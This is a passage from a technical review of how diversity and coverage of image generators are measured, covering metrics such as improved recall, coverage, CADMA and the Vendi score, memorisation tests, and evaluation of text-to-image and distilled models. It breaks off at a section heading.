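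CADMA's main score is biased toward realistic images. The six generators with the highest main scores also have the six highest precision scores, in the same order. A generated image can pair with a real one only if the two are close enough, so more realistic images produce more pairs even if they are no more varied. Better models may well improve in both realism and variety, but the main score doesn't separate the two.

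On bedroom images, where the generators differ more, the metrics largely agree. Of the seven generators that both papers scored, ADM ranked first on improved recall, coverage and CADMA, followed by an improved version of the early diffusion model DDPM, and the Projected GAN ranked last on all three. ADM scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.69 on these metrics, and the Projected GAN scored 0.22, 0.24 and 0.11.

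### Why latent diffusion scores both 0.21 and 0.76

Dombrowski and colleagues report a score of 0.21 for latent diffusion on the improved recall metric, while Farnia and colleagues report 0.76. The difference could come from the embedding, the model version, the reference images or the guidance.

The two papers scored very different sets of images. The latent diffusion images that Stein and colleagues released have an FID of 4.3, while those of Dombrowski and colleagues have an FID of 26.09. Both FIDs use Inception-v3, so a change of embedding can't explain the difference.

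Guidance is the most likely cause of the difference. The images that scored 0.21 for recall had a precision of 0.96, and strong guidance typically produces this combination of high precision, low recall and poor FID. Dombrowski and colleagues also ran the same model without class labels, which removes guidance, and scored it with the same embedding and reference images. Improved recall rose to 0.68, which rules out the reference images as the main cause. But removing the labels also made the images worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. Precision fell to 0.61 and coverage to 0.28, and some of the gain in recall may come from the large spheres around poor images. Dombrowski and colleagues don't report the guidance strength they used with labels.

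The embedding may account for part of the gap. ADM scored 0.62 with Inception-v3 and 0.79 with DINOv2, although its sampling settings may have differed too. DINOv2 does not guarantee a high score, however, as the results for DiT show:

| Source of the DiT result | Embedding | Guidance scale | Improved recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | DINOv2 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Stein and colleagues | DINOv2 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
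| Dombrowski and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Not stated | 0.34 |
| Farnia and colleagues | DINOv2 | Not stated | 0.11 |

The lowest and highest scores both use DINOv2. The score of 0.11 comes from a test of sampling methods that push generated images apart, and was measured without any such push. That test probably used fewer images, since its real photographs had a Vendi score of only 1,748 instead of 2,534, and the Vendi score rises with the number of images. Pushing the images apart raised the improved recall score to 0.16 at most.

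Both papers cite the same 2022 work on latent diffusion, and nothing in either suggests that they used different versions of the model. Guidance therefore explains most of the gap between 0.21 and 0.76, and the embedding probably explains some of the rest.

Some metrics rise when guidance increases. *CADMA* scored the two released sets of DiT images, and its main score rose from 0.79 at a guidance scale of 1.5 to 0.83 at 4.0. Its collapse score, which counts surplus generated images, also rose, from 0.04 to 0.15. Clipped Coverage rose too, and Salvy and colleagues found that real images with some generated neighbours gained more of them, while those with none stayed uncovered. On their own, Clipped Coverage and the main *CADMA* score would suggest that strong guidance had improved the model's variety.

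Improved recall can also mislead in the other direction, by staying fairly high when a model's images are poor. Dombrowski and colleagues also ran the EDM-2 models without class labels, and the largest model's images had an FID of 124. Its coverage fell from 0.97 to 0.07 and its Image Retrieval Score from 0.75 to 0.05, but its improved recall fell only from 0.71 to 0.60. They had not trained any of these networks to work without labels and gave them a placeholder instead, which may be why the images were so poor.

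### Heart ultrasound and chest X-rays

The lowest scores come from medicine. In the heart ultrasound test, frames from a published synthetic dataset matched only 692 of the 7,465 training videos, for a corrected Image Retrieval Score of 14.3%. Because the interval for real videos is wide, the corrected score could be from about 12% to 16%. Dombrowski and colleagues write that they used 1,159 synthetic frames, but their estimate is consistent with 1,277, the number of real frames in the comparison. With 1,159 frames, the corrected score would be closer to 16%.

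The choice of metric alone is unlikely to explain a score this low, but the embedding may contribute. The dataset's creators had already used the same frame-matching network to protect patients' privacy. If they removed synthetic videos that looked too much like a training video, they would also have removed some of the matches that this score counts. Dombrowski and colleagues trained a small EDM-2 model on the same collection and measured a score of 0.60 with SwAV. Both the generator and the embedding had changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

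Salvy and colleagues scored a GAN trained on about 110,000 chest X-rays. Its Clipped Coverage was 0.03, the score a set of 3% real X-rays and 97% junk would get, and its Clipped Density was 0.06. They take this as a clear sign that the model is not ready for use, which may be right. But these scores do not show that the GAN lost 97% of the variety in its training data. If every generated X-ray differed from the real ones in the same way, such as by being slightly blurred, nearly all of them could fall outside the real neighbourhoods even if they showed the full range of patients and diseases.

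### Training on part of the data

Farnia and colleagues trained StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, half of it and a tenth of it. They also trained a latent diffusion model on a full set of portraits and on subsets as small as a quarter of it.

| Generator | Share of training data | Improved recall | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | All | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,203 |
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1,432 |
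| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | 1/10 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 255 |
| Latent diffusion, portraits | All | 0.44 | 0.74 | 295 |
| Latent diffusion, portraits | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 261 |
| Latent diffusion, portraits | 1/4 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 170 |

Improved recall fell steadily, but coverage hardly changed for StyleGAN-XL, although the Vendi score dropped by almost 90%. This is another reason to doubt that StyleGAN-XL's coverage of 0.96 reflects the variety of its images.

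Farnia and colleagues propose that generators lack variety partly because their training sets do. They prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score rises with the number of images, so a finite training set looks less varied than its source, and so will the output of a generator that imitates it. The proof is sound, but the effect is too small to explain these results. Suppose StyleGAN-XL had only replayed images from a random tenth of ImageNet, or roughly 100,000 photographs. A sample of 20,000 would contain about 1,900 repeats but otherwise be as varied as any 20,000 photographs from the whole collection. Its Vendi score would be close to the 2,534 of real images, whereas the measured score was 255. The generator must have learned much less variety than its training set contained.

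### When a high score means copying

A generator that outputs random copies from its whole training set would score very well on these metrics. Dombrowski and colleagues define the ideal case for their score as a model that has perfectly memorised every training image. After the correction, such a model would score higher than real photographs, because copies match the training images more evenly than new photographs do. With two held-out photographs per training photograph, SwAV's matches covered 64% of ImageNet, which gives an estimate of about 0.68 for real data. A perfect copier would have an estimate of 1 and a corrected score of about 1.5.

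A generator that scores above 1 should therefore be tested for copying. The generator that Dombrowski and colleagues steered with the embeddings of training images scored 1.51 on portraits, 1.08 on chest X-rays and 1.04 on heart ultrasound. It may have produced new images near every training image, or it may have copied some of them. Dombrowski and colleagues write that memorisation still needs analysis.

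**Held-out images.** An evaluator can compute the score twice, once against the training images and once against real images that the generator never saw. A generator that copies should do better on the first. We can calculate the difference for coverage with k = 5, if the generator outputs 50,000 random copies and each reference set has 50,000 images:

| Generator | Coverage of training images | Coverage of held-out images |
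|---|---|---|
| Copies a training set of 50,000 | 0.998 | 0.914 |
| Copies a training set of 1.28 million | 0.971 | 0.967 |
| Perfect, makes only new images | 0.969 | 0.969 |

In the first row, a training image counts as uncovered only if none of the 50,000 copies is of that image or one of its five nearest neighbours, which has a probability of about e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. Coverage of held-out images is lower because random copying produces repeats, leaving only about 31,600 distinct images. The gap between the two scores reveals the copying. With a training set the size of ImageNet, the gap almost disappears, because the copies are effectively a random sample of real photographs and few of them match anything in the reference set. Using held-out images prevents a generator from gaining much by copying but does not penalise copying.

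**Distance to the nearest training image.** A more direct test is to measure the distance from each generated image to its closest match in the entire training set, and to do the same for held-out photographs. If the generated images are systematically closer, the generator may be copying. But strong guidance can have the same effect, because it moves images towards regions crowded with training images. A poor generator that copies a few training images and otherwise produces unrealistic ones can still have a large average distance, so the smallest distances are more informative than the average.

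Salvy and colleagues list several tests for memorisation, including the authenticity score of Alaa and colleagues, but do not run them. The authenticity test flags a generated image as a likely copy if it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other training image. This adjusts the threshold for how closely packed the training images are. The score is the share of generated images that the test does not flag.

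The authenticity test flags an image when the image and its closest training image are each other's nearest neighbours. It always flags exact copies, but it also flags many new images. If new images and training images are scattered evenly, it flags two-thirds of the new images on a line and about half in a space with many dimensions. A perfect generator could therefore have an authenticity of around 0.5 without copying anything. To interpret a generator's authenticity, the evaluator needs to know the authenticity of held-out photographs.

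M3-Score, the medical metric by Nishankar and colleagues, reports coverage and copying separately. A generator that reproduced its training scans would score well on coverage and badly on copying, instead of getting one good overall score.

Stein and colleagues tested released generators and found that the models memorise some training images from small, simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, but not necessarily from larger ones such as ImageNet. They also found no existing metric that could distinguish memorisation from other problems, such as underfitting or a loss of variety, so an evaluator who suspects copying still has to look at the closest pairs of generated and training images.

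## Measurements of text-to-image models

A text-to-image model makes each picture from a written prompt, so its coverage score depends on the prompts as well as on the model. The training images are also often secret or too numerous to search.

### Stand-in reference sets

Evaluators usually substitute a public dataset for the training set. They often use the 2014 validation set of COCO, which has about 41,000 photographs of everyday scenes with several captions each. CC12M contains 12 million captioned images from the web, and GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects from six regions of the world.

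The same model can get very different scores depending on which images stand in for its training data. In *Diversity Has Always Been There in Your Visual Autoregressive Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Infinity-2B, which generates a coarse image and then adds detail at finer and finer scales. Its coverage was 0.832 on 5,000 COCO photographs, but 0.007 on both AFHQ (animal faces) and CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits).

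The prompts probably explain much of this difference. The team used 5,000 different captions for COCO, but for AFHQ they generated about 5,000 images from each of three prompts, such as "A face of a cat". Infinity-2B may be able to produce a much wider range of cats than it did for that prompt. Its images may also have differed from the AFHQ photographs in framing or lighting, which would lower coverage even if the generated images showed every kind of cat.

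Coverage also depends on sample size. With 30,000 captions from COCO 2014, Infinity-2B's coverage was only 0.651. If the reference set was the full validation set, the expected coverage of a perfect generator with k = 5 would fall only from 0.969 to 0.937. The rest of the drop is probably because neighbourhoods are smaller in a larger reference set.

### Marginal and conditional diversity

Marginal diversity is the variety among images from all prompts pooled together. Conditional diversity is the variety among images from a single prompt, usually averaged over many prompts. If we measure variety as the average squared distance from the mean, the two are related by a standard identity:

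$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert g-\mu\rVert^2}_{\text{all images pooled}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert g-\mu_c\rVert^2}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mu_c-\mu\rVert^2}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

g is the embedding of a generated image, μ_c is the mean embedding for its prompt c, and μ is the mean embedding over all prompts. The first term on the right is the conditional diversity. A model can have high marginal diversity with almost no conditional diversity if the prompts are varied enough.

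Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 prompts and a separate reference set of 10,000 photographs showing the same mix of scenes. For each prompt, model A picks one realistic image at random and returns that same image every time. Model B picks a new one each time. With k = 5, their expected scores are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, one image per prompt | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Coverage, ten images per prompt | 0.969 | 1.000 |
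| Different images among ten from one prompt | 1 | 10 |

With one image per prompt, the two models' outputs have the same distribution, so no score computed on the pooled images can distinguish them. Generating ten images per prompt barely helps coverage distinguish them, because it is already close to its maximum. But Model A's improved recall would drop to zero, because exact copies have a radius of zero.

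Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, therefore measured the two kinds of diversity separately. For marginal diversity they used improved recall. For conditional diversity they generated N images from each prompt and averaged the cosine similarity S over all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N^2-N}\sum_{i\neq j} S\bigl(f(g_i), f(g_j)\bigr)$$

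Here g_i is the i-th generated image, and f is DreamSim, the embedding that combines three networks. A lower average similarity means more diversity. Like the Vendi score, this measure needs no reference set.

PerCo, one of the models tested, behaves much like model A. It is an image compressor that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a photograph from a caption and a compressed code. It had the highest marginal diversity and the lowest conditional diversity of the three tested models that take images as input. Its reconstructions of different photographs differed as much as the photographs did, but repeated reconstructions of one photograph looked nearly the same. Heavier compression raised conditional diversity, because the codes left more for the model to fill in.

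### Older and newer Stable Diffusion models

Astolfi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the images from text-to-image models had become less varied as the models improved. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the larger SDXL, and SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. To calculate the improved recall metric, they generated one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions and used Inception-v3 embeddings. To measure conditional diversity, they generated ten images for each of 5,000 captions. They also measured realism and prompt consistency, which is how well an image matches its prompt.

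Astolfi and colleagues ran each model at many settings, plotted the results, and looked for the Pareto front, the settings that no other tested setting beat on both plotted measures. In the plots of diversity against consistency, Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached the highest improved recall and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the highest conditional diversity. SDXL had the best consistency but produced less varied images. SDXL-Turbo had slightly higher precision than Stable Diffusion 2.1 but much lower recall.

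SDXL's ranking on the pooled measures is less certain. It was far from the Pareto front for precision and recall, but on the front for the conditional versions of realism and diversity, which use DreamSim. Astolfi and colleagues suggest that SDXL's images lack fine detail, to which Inception-v3 is sensitive. If so, part of its poor recall comes from the embedding. The evidence that the older versions were more varied is stronger, because the conditional measure gave the same result with a different embedding and no reference images.

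Of the settings tested, guidance and filtering had the largest effects. Stronger guidance usually improved consistency and realism but reduced diversity. Consistency improved most when the guidance scale rose from 1.01 to 3.0, and realism mostly stopped improving beyond 7.5. Filtering means generating several images and keeping those that best match the prompt, here according to CLIP. It also reduced diversity, but less than guidance did. An evaluator who compares one model's filtered images with another's unfiltered ones could therefore mistake the filter's effect for a difference between the models.

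The same analysis on GeoDE used 27 objects in six regions, giving 162 prompts, such as "a chair in Africa", with 180 images for each. Recall depends much more on conditional diversity here than on COCO, because only 27 prompts describe each region. A model that always made the same picture for a given prompt would produce only 27 different images of Africa.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally had the best trade-off between precision and recall in every region, and all the models did worse on Africa and West Asia than elsewhere. SDXL narrowed the gap between Africa and Europe in diversity and consistency, but much of that gain disappeared in SDXL-Turbo. The gaps between regions widened at the settings that produced the most realistic images.

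All these models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Astolfi and colleagues also tested only open models, because evaluating closed ones was very expensive or sometimes impossible.

### How much detail the prompt gives

*The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length and detail of prompts affect the scores. A language model that can read images captioned a million CC12M images at four levels of detail, with median lengths of one, two, five and eight words. One image had the captions "Building", "Grand building", "Grand building, ornate domes" and "Golden domes and buildings against a clear sky".

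Comparing the variety of real and generated images for the same caption requires many real images per caption. The team used a network that embeds text and images together to find CC12M images that matched each caption, and kept only captions with at least 20 matches. They then removed images until every level of caption detail used the same pool of images, and sampled 5,000 captions per level. Each model generated 20 images per caption, or 100,000 per level.

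The main models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large. The team also tested Infinity and the fast diffusion model FLUX.1 [schnell], but did not report coverage for either. A second experiment used ImageNet labels of increasing specificity, such as "working dog", "sled dog" and "Siberian husky". A third used captions of up to 100 words from the Densely Captioned Images collection, without comparing the results to real images.

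Images generated from the same caption became less varied as captions became more detailed. The table gives the average Vendi score (the effective number of distinct images) for 20 images generated from one CC12M caption, so the highest possible score is 20.

| Model and prompts | 1 word | 2 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, expanded prompts | 15.1 | 13.0 | 10.9 | 9.7 |
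| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 5.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, expanded prompts | 14.7 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

Coverage, by contrast, generally rose as captions became more detailed. The CC12M values, which appear only in plots, run from roughly 0.15 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues explain that the captions describe real images in the collection, so more detail steers the model towards those images. PerCo is the extreme case, because its input describes a photograph almost completely. Some of the variety measured with longer captions therefore comes from the captions, so higher coverage doesn't mean that the model itself has become more varied.

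A small experiment suggests why short prompts can give poor results. Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points from four clusters labelled "white dog", "white cat", "black dog" and "black cat", then asked it for "cat". At each step, a diffusion model needs to know in which direction to move a noisy image x to make it more probable. Call this direction s. For "cat" it should be a weighted average of the directions for the two kinds of cat:

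$$s(x\mid\text{cat}) = \sum_i w_i\, s(x\mid i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x\mid i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)}$$

Here i and j stand for "white cat" and "black cat", and p(x | i) is the probability of x under label i. Almost all the weight should go to the white direction when x is near the white cats. Zhang and colleagues argue that diffusion models learn the directions but not these weights. A model that gives both directions equal weight will move x towards the middle, between the white and black cats, where there are no cats.

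Without guidance, the trained model had a Vendi score of 1.43 for "cat", compared with 1.82 for the training data. With a guidance scale of 3, its score fell to 1.03, so it was effectively making one picture. A model trained on the general labels did not lose variety in this way when prompted with "black dog". The paper acknowledges that real prompts are less clear-cut, but the experiment suggests one reason why models trained on detailed captions might do badly on short ones.

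### Expanding prompts with a language model

If short prompts produce similar images, one remedy is to rewrite the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn each caption into 20 different prompts of about 30 words, then generated one image from each. For one-word captions, this raised the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 5.6 to 14.7, above the score for real images (see table).

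Expansion also raised coverage in most cases, especially for short captions. But it lowered precision and density, a related score that counts how many real images' neighbourhoods each generated image falls in. The language model may add details that are absent from the reference images, which would make more of the generated images fall far from them. The images also matched the original caption less well. On a test in which a second model answers yes-or-no questions about the image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's score for one-word captions fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

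When the reference set is a stand-in for the training data, precision can fall even if the images are no worse. For the prompt "stringed instrument", a model may draw a mandolin, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include mandolins. A good picture of one could therefore lower precision without raising coverage.

An evaluator has to decide whether to count the language model that rewrites prompts as part of the generator. If an image service always rewrites prompts, testing with rewriting makes sense because users get the variety of the whole system. To measure what the image model learned, the evaluator should turn rewriting off.

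Changing how guidance is applied also increased variety. Interval guidance, which applies guidance only during the middle steps of generation, raised the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for one-word captions from 5.6 to 10.7. This method and two others brought the images closer to the real data overall, but they too reduced precision.

### Is Stable Diffusion 1.5 closer to real data than 3.5 Large?

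Zhang and colleagues report that, by Fréchet distance with DINOv2, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were closer to the CC12M images than those from 3.5 Large, which came out about two years later. Newer models did not always have lower coverage, however. At a guidance scale of 5, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium had similar coverage, SDXL was slightly behind, and 3.5 Large, the largest model, was lowest.

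The newer models also had higher precision and density, so low realism is unlikely to explain the low coverage of 3.5 Large. The low conditional diversity in the table is a more likely cause.

Using CC12M as a stand-in for the model's training data may also affect the score. CC12M contains ordinary web images, while Zhang and colleagues mention that the developers of 3.5 Large tuned the model to make attractive ones. If the tuning images included few dull or badly lit photographs, the model may have learned to avoid making them. Such photographs may also have been scarce in the original training data, and the score cannot distinguish between these causes.

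Comparing models at the same guidance scale is not entirely fair either, because the scale affects their scores differently. As it rose from 3 to 9, the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell steadily, while the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large fell at first, then rose again at 9. Zhang and colleagues suspect that oversaturated colours caused the rise, since DINOv2 registers them as differences between images.

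### When recall and coverage disagree

Wang and colleagues wanted to make Infinity's images more varied without retraining it. Their method, DiverseVAR, weakens the dominant patterns in the model's internal features at two of the early, coarse scales, where the layout of the picture forms. (Another method with the same name, from Park and Phunyaphibarn (2025), in *DiverseVAR*, adds noise to the prompt's embedding instead.)

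On AFHQ and CelebA-HQ, the method raised the coverage of the larger Infinity-8B, but only to 0.005 and 0.013 respectively. It did not raise the model's improved recall score, which was zero on both datasets. These scores are too low to support the conclusion that the model now reproduces more of the real images.

The recall scores of zero may result from the prompts, a few short ones that were each used to generate thousands of images. If those images are nearly alike, the spheres around them are too small to contain any real photographs. Coverage can still rise slightly if a few generated images move into the neighbourhoods of real ones. The difference between the two metrics therefore shows that the generated faces barely overlap with the real ones in the embedding space, but it is weak evidence about whether they became more varied.

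On the 5,000 COCO captions, by contrast, Infinity-8B's score on improved recall rose from 0.563 to 0.585, while coverage stayed at 0.892. Wang and colleagues' tests on Infinity-2B are more informative because they tried changing different sets of scales. The results below are for 30,000 COCO captions and include GenEval, a test of whether images contain the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt.

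| Scales changed | Improved recall | Coverage | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.651 | 28.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 6 (the default) | 0.385 | 0.690 | 23.0 | 0.70 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.432 | 0.710 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 0.499 | 0.700 | 15.9 | 0.62 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.544 | 0.687 | 14.7 | 0.59 |

The first changes raised both recall and coverage, which suggests a real gain in variety. After that, recall kept rising while coverage fell, probably because the images became more scattered without getting close to more real photographs. FID improved throughout, so an evaluator who relied on FID or improved recall would choose the version whose images matched their prompts least.

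The pooled recall, coverage and FID scores do not measure whether each image matches its prompt. They would not change if we shuffled the images so that every one had the wrong caption. An evaluator therefore has to report prompt consistency alongside them.

### Distilled models

Many current image generators are distilled: a fast "student" model is trained to imitate a slower "teacher" in far fewer steps. The teacher's images can then serve as the reference set. Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye (2026) did this in *TWIST*, with SDXL as the teacher. They computed improved recall for each of 128 prompts by comparing 32 images from a student with 64 from the teacher, using DINOv2 features and k = 3, and averaged the results. As a baseline, they also scored new images from the teacher.

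| Model | Steps | Improved recall per prompt | Precision | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (teacher) | 50 | 0.826 | 0.800 | 5.6 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 4 | 0.454 | 0.625 | 4.7 |
| DMD2 | 1 | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3.8 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 0.114 | 0.577 | 3.3 |

Relative to the baseline, SDXL-Turbo reaches about 14% of the achievable recall and SDXL-Lightning about 55%. Some of this shortfall may come from a change in style, since a student's images can be as varied as the teacher's and still look different from them. The lower precision suggests this happened to some extent. But the Vendi scores, which are computed without the teacher's images, also fell, so the students did lose variety.

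These scores measure only the variety lost in distillation. If SDXL itself had lost some kind of image found in its training data, a distilled model could match SDXL perfectly without producing that kind of image.

The same test shows how higher recall can be misleading when samples are small. Baghayi-Nejad and colleagues also tested MoNO, a method that adjusts the random starting noise to make each new image differ from the previous ones. At MoNO's stronger setting, SDXL-Lightning's recall rose to 0.888, higher than the teacher's, but its precision fell to 0.093, meaning that over 90% of its images were outside the teacher's range. With only 32 images per prompt, a few outliers can raise recall a lot.

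Distilled student models appear to lose much of their variety at the start of generation. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) compared students and teachers step by step, and found that the response to different starting noise dropped most in the first step. When the teacher did that part and the student did its last three steps as usual, most of the variety returned. Similarly, in *TWIST*, letting the teacher take the first step raised SDXL-Turbo's recall from 0.114 to 0.540, but lowered its precision from 0.577 to 0.500.

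Some papers on newer distilled models use "coverage" differently. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) defines it as the chance that at least one of k images satisfies the prompt. The paper compares five distilled "student" models, including Qwen-Image-Lightning and Z-Image-Turbo, with their slower "teachers". Every student did better than its teacher with one image, but in 16 of 20 comparisons the teacher overtook the student within 256 images.

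A student model can beat its teacher when each generates one image per prompt but lose when each generates several. Suppose the student always succeeds on 60% of prompts and never on the rest, while the teacher succeeds half the time on every prompt. If a prompt counts as a success when any of its images succeeds, the student leads by 60% to 50% with one image per prompt, but the teacher leads by 94% to 60% with four. Such a reversal is good evidence that the students generate repetitive images, but it does not show what share of real images they can reproduce.

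Other recent papers compare generated images only with one another. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) uses DINOv3 and CLIP to measure differences among nine images per prompt, and *It's Never Too Late* (2026) does something like this with several other measures of similarity.

### Preference-tuned and fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune an image model to produce pictures people like, using a second model that predicts human preferences. This could reduce variety, because the image model can earn a high reward by repeating one popular style. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem and tests for it with a new benchmark, DivGenBench. There appears to be no published comparison of coverage or improved recall before and after preference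 tuning. One would be fairly easy to make for an open model, using the untuned version's images as the reference set, as *TWIST* does with the teacher's.

Small fine-tuned models are also promising for measuring coverage because their training images are often known and few enough to search in full. The eardrum model in *CLUE* is one example, although its cut-off probably changed between comparisons. Published coverage scores for such models seem rare.

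### A text-to-image model with public training data

In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) removed the need to compare against a stand-in dataset by releasing 100 million captioned training images and another million for testing. They trained a model on the training set, generated one image for each of 50,000 fixed captions from the test set, and compared these with the test images using DINOv2. They also scored 50,000 real images the same way.

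| Images | Precision | Improved recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, guidance 1.75 | 0.917 | 0.530 | 0.806 |
| Model, guidance 4.0 | 0.933 | 0.765 | 0.906 |
| Model, guidance 6.25 | 0.942 | 0.792 | 0.908 |
| Real images | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.967 |

At its best setting, the model reached 83% of the baseline for improved recall and 94% of it for coverage. The evaluation probably used a sample of the test images as its reference set, because with k = 5, 50,000 real images would cover only about 22% of a million others, not the 96.7% in the table.

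Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that stronger guidance raised both recall and coverage, although it usually lowers them. They don't explain the result, but two reasons are plausible. They trained the model for only one pass through the data, so its images at weak guidance may have been too poor to fall near real ones. They also used one image for each of 50,000 captions, so most of the variety comes from the captions, and following them more closely could make the pooled images more varied. Images generated from the same caption may still have become more alike, but the team didn't measure this, so the result doesn't show that guidance increased conditional diversity.

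### How to run a sound comparison

These studies suggest the following protocol for comparing text-to-image models:

1. Choose a captioned reference set, using the training images or a held-out sample from the same source if they are available. If the set is a stand-in, treat the scores as a comparison between models and not as the share of the training data that each can reproduce.
2. Give every model the same captions, and make sure they describe the same mix of scenes as the reference images. Report any rewriting of prompts.
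3. Generate one image per caption for the marginal score. Generate at least ten per caption, for a smaller set of captions, to measure conditional diversity.
4. Fix the guidance scale, number of steps and any filtering before looking at the scores. Repeat the comparison at several guidance scales, because the same scale can affect two models differently.
5. Measure a baseline on real images with the same settings.
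6. Report precision and prompt consistency next to the diversity scores.

Randomly chosen real images give too low a baseline in step 5 if the prompts are the captions of the reference photographs. Each photograph then has one generated image that is meant to resemble it, so a perfect generator would score above the 0.969 that the formula predicts for independent samples. To avoid this, the evaluator can split the captioned photographs into two halves, using the captions from one half as prompts and the photographs from the other half as the reference set. The photographs that belong to the prompts then provide the baseline.

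An evaluator can also compute coverage separately for each prompt and take the average. This requires several real images per prompt, which Zhang and colleagues found by searching for matches. With 20 real and 20 generated images, the usual k = 5 is too lenient, because each neighbourhood includes more than a quarter of the other real images. With k = 2, a perfect generator has an expected score of 0.77, and repetition is easier to detect.

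Evaluators should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts instead of individual images. Images from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 20 images from each of 100 prompts contain less independent information than 2,000 images from different prompts.

Generating the images takes the most computing time. Zhang and colleagues needed about 4 hours of GPU time to generate 100,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 175 hours with 3.5 Large.

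## Checks against human judgement and counted attributes

Two coverage scores that use the same embedding may agree only because both miss the differences that the embedding fails to capture. Human judgement and counts of visible features, such as the colours of generated cars, provide more independent evidence. Few studies have directly compared recall or coverage with either kind of evidence.

### Judging realism does not test variety

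Salvy and colleagues compared Clipped Coverage with human error rates from Stein and colleagues, who had asked people whether single images were real or generated. The correlation was above 0.8 for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, but was not significant for portraits. Salvy and colleagues take this as evidence that the score aligns well with human judgement.

But the participants were judging realism. Clipped Density, which measures realism, also had correlations above 0.8 on the same three collections, so the comparison can't show that Clipped Coverage measures anything other than realism. Each correlation also comes from at most 13 generators. The result does suggest that unrealistic images don't inflate Clipped Coverage much, as they are known to do with improved recall.

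### Asking people which set is more varied

In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) studied variety itself by showing people two sets of images side by side and asking which was more diverse. People could also answer that the sets were equally diverse or that they couldn't tell.

A pilot study used 240 generated images whose variety the researchers controlled, covering ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flowers and colour. For that pair, one set had roses in eight colours, another had eight kinds of red flower, and a third had eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour. The first and third sets are equally diverse in colour, and the second is less diverse.

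When the question did not name the attribute, people gave the expected answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, about the rate expected from guessing. This shows that the question was ambiguous, not that people can't see variety. For example, eight red flowers of different species vary in species but not in colour, and someone who noticed the species had no way of knowing that only colour counted.

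Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four, but only to 53.3% for sets of eight. When people first had to count the different colours (or materials, or backgrounds) in each set, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%. Some of the remaining errors came from the images. In one set of chairs meant to be diverse, everyone counted only three or four materials because several looked alike.

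The main study used the counting version to compare five text-to-image models on 86 concept-attribute pairs. Each model made 20 images per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into sets of eight, and five people rated each comparison. Including the pilot, 20 people gave 24,591 answers. The full design would have required about 43,000, so some comparisons must have had fewer sets or raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance, was above 0.8 throughout. No model was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1.

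The researchers then checked how often the set chosen using the Vendi score matched the one people chose. The two matched about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons in which people's counts differed by more than four. The score was little better than chance at identifying sets that people considered equally diverse.

Some of the embeddings came from a model that takes a question along with the image. Asking about the relevant attribute had no consistent advantage over asking the unrelated question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", so the text probably had little effect on the embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that can read images, did better than the embeddings. When told to count the attribute's values in each pilot set, it was more accurate than the human raters.

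Albuquerque and colleagues had no reference images, so they could not test recall or coverage. No published study appears to compare those scores with human judgements of variety.

An embedding made for one attribute can match human judgement more closely. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) showed 25 people 22 pairs of group pictures and asked which picture in each pair had less similar faces. Their choices had a correlation of 0.91 with the average similarity between faces in a face-recognition embedding. But the choices were probably easy, because each pair contained an ordinary FLUX image and one from a method for making faces more distinct, and the two kinds of image formed separate clusters.

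### Why people overlook what is missing

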